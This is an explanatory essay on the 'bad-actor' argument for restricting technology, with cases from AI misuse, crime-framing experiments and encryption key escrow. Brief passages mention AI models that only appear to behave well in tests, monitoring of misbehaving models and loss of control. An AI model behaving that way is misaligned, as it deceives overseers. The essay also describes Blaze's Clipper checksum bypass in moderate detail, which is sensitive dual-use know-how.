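# How the bad-actor framing has steered technology regulation and what it leaves out

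## What a bad-actor argument claims

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all its customers. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the limits after a security review.

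A bad-actor argument is an argument that governments or companies should restrict a technology because malicious people would use it to do harm. Officials have argued this way about encryption, exports, social media and AI, and the people they have in mind exist. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reported that criminals were already using AI to automate fraud, and that others were using it to make pornographic fakes of people who had not consented.

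The difficulty starts with dual use, meaning that one technology serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that steers it away from toxic compounds and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It proposed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents such as VX. Banning the software to stop people from finding toxins would also stop them from using it to find drugs.

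People usually propose an access restriction instead, which is a rule or technical measure that limits who may obtain or use a technology. Treaties limit who can buy the ingredients of chemical weapons. An AI company can keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it only through an interface, where staff can check who the customers are, filter requests and cut off anyone who abuses the service.

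### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Source premise: the harm comes mainly from people who intend it.
2. Uplift premise: the technology adds materially to what those people could do without it.
3. Denial premise: a restriction would keep the technology from them for long enough to matter.
4. Cost premise: the restriction costs everyone else, including defenders and researchers, less than the harm it prevents.
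5. Keeper premise: whoever keeps access, be it an agency, a company or a state, will neither cause harm with the technology nor lose control of it.

Conclusion: governments or companies should restrict access to the technology.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Anthropic objected to the June order mostly over uplift, arguing that the flaws Fable 5 found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. Restricting one tool does little if an attacker can get an equivalent elsewhere.

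A restriction can keep a capability from some bad actors without stopping all of them. Anderljung and Hazell concede that a determined person might get around controls on a toxin-predicting model by training another one, but they still want the controls because fewer people would then be able to do the harm. That is a fair point, so an imperfect restriction does not refute the bad-actor argument. But anyone making the argument has to say how well the restriction would work, and for how long.

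The premise that restrictions also harm legitimate users follows from dual use. An attacker and a security engineer may both ask an AI model for the best ways into a particular network, and the model often cannot tell them apart. Anderljung and Hazell add a less obvious harm, which is that society becomes less able to find flaws in the most capable models if academics lose access to them.

The source premise differs from the rest because a restriction can be worth having even when the premise is false. Suppose malicious people cause a tenth of the harm that some technology does. Stopping them might still be sensible and take little effort. But it no longer follows that the restriction has dealt with the danger, and a government that believes it has may leave the other nine tenths unaddressed.

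Anderljung and Hazell favour some restrictions on capabilities but do not treat them as the normal response to crime. Police mostly punish offences after the fact, when the response can take account of what a person actually did. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability is justified when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is great and the restriction can reduce misuse without affecting much else. States try to keep nuclear weapons out of new hands, for example, because defence against them is poor and retaliation risks escalation. The best way to defend a bad-actor argument in another field is to show that the field resembles nuclear weapons in these respects.

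### Four sources of harm

Malicious use is one way a technology can do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, then head of a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, found that analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accident. Misuse means people using a system unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accident means a system behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for adding a structural perspective, because a technology can change the situation in which people act and so cause harm even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

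Their illustration is the European railway system before 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or hardly at all. According to a prominent interpretation of the First World War, this helped turn a crisis full of defensive moves into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the other might fear losing its power to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first, even if no AI system fired a weapon.

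The distinction matters because each view leads to a different remedy. People who see misuse look at a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while people who see an accident want a more careful or more competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both groups focus on the last link in the causal chain. In a structural case, one could replace that last person and the risk would stay about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

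Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and helped write its plan for the safety of very capable AI. That plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts severe risks into misuse, mistakes, structural risks and misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing or doing something its developers and users did not intend. Mistakes and misalignment both count as accidents or malfunctions in the older scheme, though "accident" is an awkward word for misalignment, since the system in some sense knows what it is doing. The plan sets structural risks aside as too varied and too hard for a single developer to address. That is reasonable for one company's technical plan, but as a guide to public policy it would leave out a good deal.

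Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm "against the intent of the developer", so a developer who intends the harm fits none of their categories. They say their list is not exhaustive, and harm by those who hold the technology belongs on it as a fourth source. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI alignment tools for their own ends, names two such holders. Governments can impose objectives on AI systems by law, and the companies that build the models set their behaviour for millions of people.

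Anderljung and Hazell avoid the gap by defining misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and they count the Chinese state's surveillance of the Uyghurs as misuse. But calling a government a bad actor does not make the usual remedy, restricting access, work. An access restriction keeps a technology from outsiders and leaves it with the holder, so when the holder does the harm, the restriction protects nobody and may remove a rival or a check on the holder.

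*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American legislators, sorts the harms of AI into six groups: disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. The bad-actor argument fits security threats best. It fits disinformation in part, because some of the people who make fake images mean to deceive. Bias and job losses generally don't require anyone to intend harm.

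### Three hard cases

The four sources overlap, so real events are often hard to assign to just one. DeepMind defines structural risk as harm that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system, would not have prevented. In most cases, then, it helps to ask who could have prevented the harm by deciding differently.

A company might learn from its own tests that a feature of its product harms some users, and ship it anyway because the feature makes money. Even if nobody at the company wants anyone hurt, the harm is intentional under the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The law can reach the same answer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), on criminal liability for what AI agents do, discusses a doctrine named Systems Intentionality, which lets a court infer a corporation's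 state of mind from its policies and practices without finding a guilty individual. The case therefore belongs with harm by those who hold the technology. It also has a structural cause if competitors would have shipped the same feature and taken the customers. The company can't always escape responsibility by blaming its users. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that carmakers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even abuse that the contract forbids.

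The death of a pedestrian under an Uber self-driving car in 2018 looked at first like a plain accident, and commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat this as a structural case, and I think they are right

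 because other engineers in the same jobs would have felt the same pressure. Someone who believes that one firm order from management would have saved the victim could fairly file it under harm by the holder. Either way "accident" does not mean that nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, commenting under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

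The last case is an accident that looks like an attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured AI agent that is meant to monitor prices but sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone else. The company cannot tell whose agent it is. The operator means no harm and would pass a background check, so a rule that screens out malicious customers would let the agent through. A limit on the number of queries would stop it, and so would a way to trace the agent to its owner.

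### Safety research

Safety research does not depend on knowing who is malicious. It makes a technology less harmful, or its failures easier to find, whoever uses it. In AI it includes interpretability, which tries to understand what goes on inside a model, and amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to check alone. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability will one day expose models that only appear to behave well in tests, though in 2025 they judged the field too young for that.

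Restricting people's access overlaps with guarding against misbehaving models. Software that monitors a model's output can catch both a criminal customer and a misbehaving model, and Shah and colleagues would limit what an untrustworthy model can access, much as an employer limits a suspect employee's access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that follows instructions faithfully will also follow a malicious person's. They think some approaches could in principle avoid this conflict.

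### A worked test

A rough calculation shows what the premises commit someone to. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 100 people would attempt a certain kind of attack over some period, that a new tool raises each one's chance of success by 3 percentage points, and that a successful attack does $50 million of harm. The tool then adds three successful attacks, or $150 million of expected harm. A restriction that denies the tool to 40% of the attackers prevents

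100 × 0.03 × 0.40 × $50 million = $60 million.

If an equivalent tool appears halfway through the period, and the attacks are spread evenly over it, the figure falls to $30 million.

The 40% figure is based on the assumption that the people the rule stops are typical. The rule prevents $20 million of harm if those 40 people would have gained only 1 percentage point each, and $100 million if they would have gained 5.

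Suppose the tool also has a million legitimate users who each get $300 of value from it, and the restriction shuts out a tenth of them. They lose $30 million, while the restriction prevents $60 million of harm. Anderljung and Hazell make the same comparison by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use, here $150 million divided by $300 million, or 0.5. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuse that the restriction stops divided by the share of legitimate use that it stops, here 40% divided by 10%, or 4. The product is 2, and anything above 1 favours the restriction.

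If legitimate users are also allowed to switch to the rival tool, their loss halves too and the ratio stays at 2. If the law binds them to the restriction while attackers ignore it, they still lose the full $30 million, and the restriction only breaks even.

Researchers build models of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, and compare the result with a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. In their models AI can raise all four factors, so a tool may also bring in new attackers, which the invented test ignores. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the result of a similar calculation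 by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model anyone can reach through a public interface, lower for a gated one, and possibly higher for one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their values for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to propose any for biological weapons.

The other limitation would remain even with better data. If there are no attackers, the sum is zero, however much damage the technology does. It would be zero for the railways of 1914 and for the Uber crash. The sum also omits harm by the holder, because it has no term for what the holder might do with the technology or how the holder might lose it. Anterola and colleagues met a similar problem with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. Such research could worsen several dangers, including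 concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems, but no single attack leads from it to the harm. For that risk, they drop the calculation and propose tracking whether AI progress is running faster than its earlier trend.

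## Whether blaming a culprit changes the remedy people choose

The five premises help someone judge whether an access restriction makes sense, but they don't explain why governments choose one. If the bad-actor framing has steered regulation, officials who had described the same threat differently would have chosen a different remedy. Experiments give that claim some support, though the effects are small, and an experiment on students reading about crime cannot establish why a legislature acted.

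### Frames and causal stories

In a widely used definition from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them easier to notice and remember, in order to promote a particular view of it. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In American news during the Cold War, for example, reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

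What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians and journalists argued over whether to fight Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Almost nobody prominent argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. According to Entman, the idea therefore won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up.

The definition also makes steering hard to prove. Because a frame can already contain a remedy, finding that officials who talk about criminals also propose policing doesn't show that the framing led to the proposal. An investigator has to separate the diagnosis from the remedy and test whether changing one changes the other. Entman adds that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own beliefs. Even a hundred speeches about terrorists would therefore be weak evidence of what persuaded anyone, though they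 would show how officials talked.

The political scientist Deborah Stone concentrated on the diagnosis in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). She sorted causal stories, or accounts of who or what brought a harm about, by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone wanted the result. A story is accidental if neither is true and intentional if both are. In an inadvertent story, people acted deliberately but did not want or foresee the harm. This type includes carelessness. In a mechanical story, someone gets the result they want through a machine, or through people who act like one. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter that uses Stone's scheme, gives hurricanes and floods as examples of accidents. Its examples of intent include companies that chose higher profits over controlling their pollution.

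Each story about what caused a harm suggests its own remedy. Governments compensate the victims of an accident, punish or disarm people who meant harm, and answer carelessness with training, inspection or liability. Politicians and interest groups know this, so they fight over how a harm is classified. Campaigners try to show that a company knew about an apparent accident in advance, while the company blames customers for misusing its product. In Stone's view, the winner decides both who is to blame and who gets the authority to fix the problem.

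Stone's account gives a reason to expect the framing to steer policy, but it does not measure whether it does. Campbell (2002) reviewed research on how ideas shape policy and complained that scholars often did a poor job of identifying the mechanism that connects an idea to a decision. Psychologists can at least isolate one possible mechanism in the laboratory.

### The beast and virus experiments

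The best-known framing experiment, which Entman recounts, involves no culprit. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two programmes by how many people would die, 22% chose it.

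*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) changed the description of the problem, whereas that experiment changed the description of the remedies. In the study, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both groups saw the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 a year to more than 500, and then wrote down what Addison should do.

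Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. They counted more police, harsher penalties and new jails as enforcement, and work on root causes, schools or the economy as reform. Among students who had read about a beast, 74% chose enforcement, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The metaphor shifted opinion, but most students in both groups still wanted enforcement. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the crime figures.

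Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online. A single word produced a similar gap, with 71% choosing enforcement after "beast" and 54% after "virus". Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor made no difference. When participants instead chose which aspect of the city to investigate, 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret whatever they read next. If the same holds in politics, whoever describes an incident first has an advantage, but nobody in these experiments read a second account. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that metaphors also influenced people who could not remember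 which one they had read.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted that the word "beast" or "virus" alone was responsible. The crime report also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which fit both metaphors and might have reinforced them. No one had measured participants' views before they read the report, or how they would respond if it just called crime "a problem". Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, that added a "problem" version and a version without the supporting phrases. Participants ranked five policies.

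The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each, could easily have missed a small effect, so Steen and colleagues designed the last one, with 1,026 people, to detect one. In the two experiments that also asked for opinions beforehand, participants moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word they had read. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that both of a person's top choices were enforcement, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Some of that rise may come from a difference in the questions, since the earlier one was about big cities in general and the later one was about a city with a sudden crime wave.

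Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies, should no longer be counted as enforcement, as both teams had done. In 2011 they had asked people to place each policy on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), and the watch programmes averaged 59. When they asked again in 2014, the average was 37. They pooled the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, counted the programmes as reform, and found that 34.0% of the beast readers and 29.6% of the virus readers chose enforcement. Under the old coding, virus readers had seemed more inclined to enforcement in the pooled data. The result is fragile because its direction depends on how one answer is classified, even if the new classification is better.

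In a cleaner test in the same paper, which left out the disputed option, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better schooling. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus, a barely statistically significant difference. Political party mattered far more, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party.

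In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the original experiment with 115 participants in Germany. Those who read about a beast were again more likely to propose enforcement, but about a quarter of the answers mixed both kinds of remedy equally. The difference was significant when they set the mixed answers aside, but not when they split them between the two categories as the original study had done.

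The effect probably exists and is small, perhaps 5 to 8 percentage points. It is also only indirect evidence about the bad-actor framing. Criminals commit the crimes in both versions of the report, and neither version attributes the crimes to poor schools or unemployment. The experiments compare describing crime as an attacker with describing it as a contagion, which is quite different from comparing a malicious user with a badly designed product.

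Research on other political topics also suggests modest effects. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled experiments on political framing and found moderate effects on attitudes and hardly any on behaviour. The effects were weaker when people heard competing frames, which real controversies nearly always involve. Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. According to *Framing Effects*, an online summary of research, voters responded to the frames by falling back on their existing party loyalties, whichever way a frame pointed.

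### Individuals and conditions

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied a contrast closer to the one that matters for regulation. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) distinguished episodic news, which covers a particular person or event, from thematic news, which covers general conditions. An episodic item on poverty might follow one family, while a thematic one might report national poverty rates and cuts to benefits. In Iyengar's experiments, viewers were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their poverty after watching episodic items, and more likely to blame society or government after watching thematic ones. Television covered crime and terrorism mostly as episodes, so audiences mostly saw perpetrators and incidents.

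The pattern did not hold for unemployment, which viewers tended to blame on society whichever kind of story they saw. A story about one person can also lead an audience away from punishment. The political scientist Kimberly Gross (2008) had people read a newspaper column against mandatory minimum prison sentences. Some versions told of a woman serving a harsh sentence, and readers who felt sympathy for her became more opposed to the policy. So it matters whether the story presents the person as a villain or a victim.

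The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made a broader argument in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). Someone using the i-frame looks for the cause of a problem in individual behaviour, while someone using the s-frame looks at the system of rules, prices and products in which individuals act. They had long worked in the i-frame themselves but came to think this was a mistake. They argued that companies promote the i-frame because it draws attention away from taxes and regulation. BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which encourages people to think more about their own flights and heating and less about what oil companies sell.

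The individuals in this argument are ordinary consumers who mean no harm. In a bad-actor argument, the blame falls on a much smaller group, but a company can benefit in the same way because the cause is still said to lie with whoever used the product.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that offering a mild remedy aimed at individuals could steer people away from a stronger one. Participants became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge", in this case enrolling households in green energy unless they opted out. The loss of support disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve.

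Defenders of nudges, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reply that governments can use both approaches. They can also point out that carbon taxes are unpopular for reasons unrelated to nudges, chiefly that people dislike paying them. A company's motive for telling a story doesn't show that the story worked. To show that, Chater and Loewenstein would need cases in which lawmakers were ready to regulate but held back because they had come to blame consumers.

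### Telling steering from accompaniment

Thibodeau and Boroditsky observe that shifts in metaphor often accompany shifts in policy. Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs in the 1980s, Congress and the states lengthened prison sentences, and the American incarceration rate has more than quadrupled since. But voters' fear of crime could have produced both the war talk and the longer sentences, even if the metaphor had no effect.

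The main alternative to the idea that blame shapes the remedy is that agencies and firms choose the remedy first and the culprit afterwards. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described something like this in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), where organisations hold solutions and look for problems to attach them to. A police force may have wanted a certain power for years and ask for it again after each new outrage. A company may want rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In either case the bad actor is real and the danger may be serious, but the proposal would have been much the same without that actor.

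One way to tell the two apart is to compare the remedies chosen for the same threat when it is described differently. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention a crime-prevention programme in Chicago that treats crime as a contagious disease and tries to stop it spreading from person to person, as health workers do with tuberculosis. This remedy differs from longer sentences, but an epidemiologist ran the programme and may have brought both the description and the remedy from earlier work. Stronger evidence would come from an institution that changed its remedy after changing its mind about the cause, while its staff and powers stayed the same.

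Another sign that the framing affects the choice of remedy is that officials keep a remedy after the evidence has turned against it. Suppose investigators establish that a design fault caused most of the harm, but officials go on screening customers and leave the design alone. The reason could be the framing or the budget and staff that came with the screening, so the historian also has to ask who gained. Persistence is stronger evidence of the framing's influence when the officials gained little from the policy or lost by it.

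The order of events also helps show whether a villain prompted a proposal. If an agency sought a power before the threat appeared, or justified the same request with one villain after another, the villain probably did not prompt it. The framing may still be why the request succeeded. Agencies usually need the agreement of legislators, judges or voters, who may accept a proposal as a defence against terrorists after rejecting it as a convenience for investigators. Evidence of this would be a proposal that failed under one description and passed under another, with little else changed in between.

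The criminologist George Kelling wrote about a serial rapist who attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police withheld information that could have prevented some of the attacks. They were using it to set traps for him. Kelling blamed the metaphor of the hunt, which he said led officers to focus on catching the man and neglect warning the neighbourhood. The metaphor plausibly steered their choice, since they could have issued a warning and gained no new power by keeping quiet. But detectives may also stay quiet because a suspect who hears a warning may change his habits or leave. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know whether the officers ever discussed a warning and what they said against it.

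## Encryption and the promise of access for police alone

For more than thirty years, police and intelligence agencies have asked for a way to read encrypted communications, citing different threats at different times. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, keeps the keys on the sender's and recipient's devices, so the company carrying a message cannot read it even if a court orders it to. The agencies mostly accept that ordinary people need encryption, but they ask for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data.

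Access to encrypted data is supposed to work only for the police, so the argument for it relies heavily on the assumption that whoever holds that access will neither abuse it nor lose control of it.

### The agencies' case

A classified 1992 FBI report warned that unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process". Jarvis and Martin recount in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the FBI wanted products that protected legitimate users but that police could decrypt in real time, and wanted to ban cryptography that failed this test. In 1997 Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, told the Senate that uncrackable encryption would help "drug lords, spies, terrorists and even violent gangs". In 2014 James Comey, a later director, popularised the phrase "going dark" for the loss of evidence that police may legally collect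 but can no longer read.

The agencies also make a sound point about courts. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a British government spokesperson noted that a judge can let police into a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argued that the online world is no different. End-to-end encryption does put some evidence out of reach whatever a judge decides. The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in 2011 that police were living in a "golden age of surveillance", because phones and online services record people's locations, contacts and habits in far more detail than any earlier source. Police can have more data than before and still lose access to some evidence, since a list of someone's contacts doesn't always replace the content of a message.

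Child abuse is the hardest case for defenders of encryption. The victims often can't go to the police, so investigators depend on companies to find and report images of the abuse on their own services. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects these reports in the United States, received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change in how companies group duplicate reports. Allowing for that, the centre still counted only 29.2 million incidents in 2024, and it blamed some of the decline on Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger by default.

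Over this long history, the request for access has not always been a response to a particular crime. In 2015 Robert Litt, the senior lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, wrote in an email obtained by the *Washington Post* that Congress was hostile to a law on encryption, but that the mood could change after an attack or crime in which encryption had hindered the police. Litt already had the law in mind and was waiting for a crime that would help it pass. The criminals were real, but in this instance the bad-actor framing served mostly to win over legislators.

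### How the Clipper chip worked

The first serious attempt at exceptional access began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls between two ordinary phones. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

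The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It used key escrow, in which the government kept copies of the keys.

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a secret unit key. Two government agencies each kept one half of the information needed to rebuild that key.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary 80-bit session key, which encrypted the conversation.
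3. Each chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own unit key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short value that lets the receiving chip detect errors, and encrypted the whole 128-bit package again with a family key that all the chips shared.
4. The chip sent this package, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.
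5. Police with a court order recorded the call and the package, and used the family key to read the serial number.
6. They sent the number to the two agencies, combined the two shares into the unit key, and used that to recover the session key and then the conversation.

Splitting the unit key protected callers from a corrupt official acting alone at one agency, because the two shares were combined by exclusive-or and one share revealed nothing about the key. But the unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt every recorded call the chip had made.

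Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Labs, looked for a way to use the chip without letting the police in. The NSA had given him a card with a related chip on it, and he found the weakness in the checksum. The receiving chip did not have the sending chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the package held the real session key. It could check only the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed random packages to a chip until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts. That package would be useless to the police, but the user could still encrypt with the NSA's strong cipher.

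The search took about 42 minutes on Blaze's card, which was too slow for a phone call but not for email. The *New York Times* reported the finding in June 1994. The NSA responded that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose simpler methods, such as encrypting a message with another system first. That was probably true, but it was a poor defence of a system designed to catch those people. Blaze's flaw counts against the denial premise but not the keeper premise, because it did not expose the escrowed keys to thieves. It does show that the most experienced codemakers in the country could make a basic mistake in a new kind of system.

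### Why key escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin found four main explanations in earlier writing. The first is that cryptography had escaped government control. Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy spread around the world after its release in 1991, so criminals did not need Clipper. The second is legal challenges. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code was speech, which threatened the export limits on cryptography that gave the government its leverage over manufacturers. The third is that Congress was divided. Members introduced bills for and against escrow, and none passed. The fourth is that technology companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products the American government could open.

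Jarvis and Martin think the companies' argument decided the matter. In early 2021 they interviewed people involved in the policy, just over a fifth of the 55 they had asked. The group is small, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may be bound by secrecy or may want to protect their reputations. Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) put more weight on Congress, arguing that the White House withdrew Clipper because legislators would otherwise have done it. These accounts are compatible, since members of Congress listened to the companies in their districts. The court cases seem a weaker explanation, because the government was still appealing or winning some of them when it gave up on escrow.

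These explanations could hold even if no one had concluded that the government would lose or abuse the keys. Zimmermann did warn of abuse, telling the Senate in 1996 that a democracy can elect very bad people, who with the wrong infrastructure could watch everyone who tried to oppose them. But if Jarvis and Martin are right, key escrow failed mainly because of the cost premise.

### Why a lock cannot recognise a warrant

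The technical objection to exceptional access is that a cryptographic system can check whether someone has the right key, but not whether that person has a valid warrant, whether an officer lied to the judge, or whether a spy copied the key last year. A stolen copy works as well as the original. Engineers can protect the key with guards, logs and approvals, but these depend on people and computers that an attacker can deceive, bribe or break into.

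*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 1997), by eleven specialists including Blaze, set out the consequences of the government's requirements as stated. Police wanted access without the user's knowledge, at any hour, within about two hours of a request, and for nearly every encryption product in the world. These demands work against security, because a clerk who must release a key within two hours to any of thousands of police forces has little time to check who is asking. Companies had a reason to keep spare keys to stored files, which would be unreadable if the only key were lost, but no such reason to keep keys to phone calls, since people who lose a call can ring again.

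Most of the same group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015). By then messaging services had begun to use forward secrecy, in which devices constantly make new keys and delete the old ones, so that someone who steals a phone or a server cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Exceptional access would require someone to keep the keys that this design is meant to delete. It would also make software more complicated, and so more likely to contain mistakes like the one Blaze found. And it would collect the keys, or the power to obtain them, in a few places that foreign intelligence services would want to break into.

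They also asked which government would get access. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) notes that China's Counter-Terrorism Law already requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption. A company that had built access for Britain could no longer tell China that it was unable to comply.

Something close to the problem this objection describes happened to Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. Its firewalls used a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and cryptographers suspected that whoever chose one of its constants could predict its output and so decrypt traffic. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, 2016) found that an unknown intruder had changed that constant in Juniper's code in 2012. The design already made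 a way in possible, so the intruder only had to replace the constant. Nobody has shown that the NSA ever exploited Juniper's original version, so the case is evidence about the design, not the agency's conduct.

The best reply is that companies already guard keys that a thief could use to do enormous damage, such as the Apple signing key that makes every iPhone trust a software update. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed in 2018 that phone makers could protect an access key in the same way. Each phone would store its own passcode in encrypted form. Police with a warrant and the phone could send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it, and the phone would then lock itself permanently against changes. Because the scheme requires the physical phone, nobody could use it to read millions of messages at once.

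Critics answered that a few trusted employees use a signing key occasionally, whereas an access key would have to serve thousands of requests a year from police forces of varying honesty. That is a good reason to expect more failures, though not enough to estimate how many. Ozzie's proposal also would not help police read messages as people send them. To make that possible, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested in 2018 that a messaging company could secretly add an officer to a chat. The encryption would remain intact, but the app would have to hide a participant from its users. The app could not distinguish a court's order to add someone from an order sent by an intruder with an employee's password.

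### Salt Typhoon

American phone companies offer a test of these predictions. Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required them to design their networks so that police can tap calls when a court allows it. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government, had entered the networks of several carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and had apparently reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

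The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting American civilian networks, confirmed much of this in November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about requests police had made under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use the information about police requests to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching.

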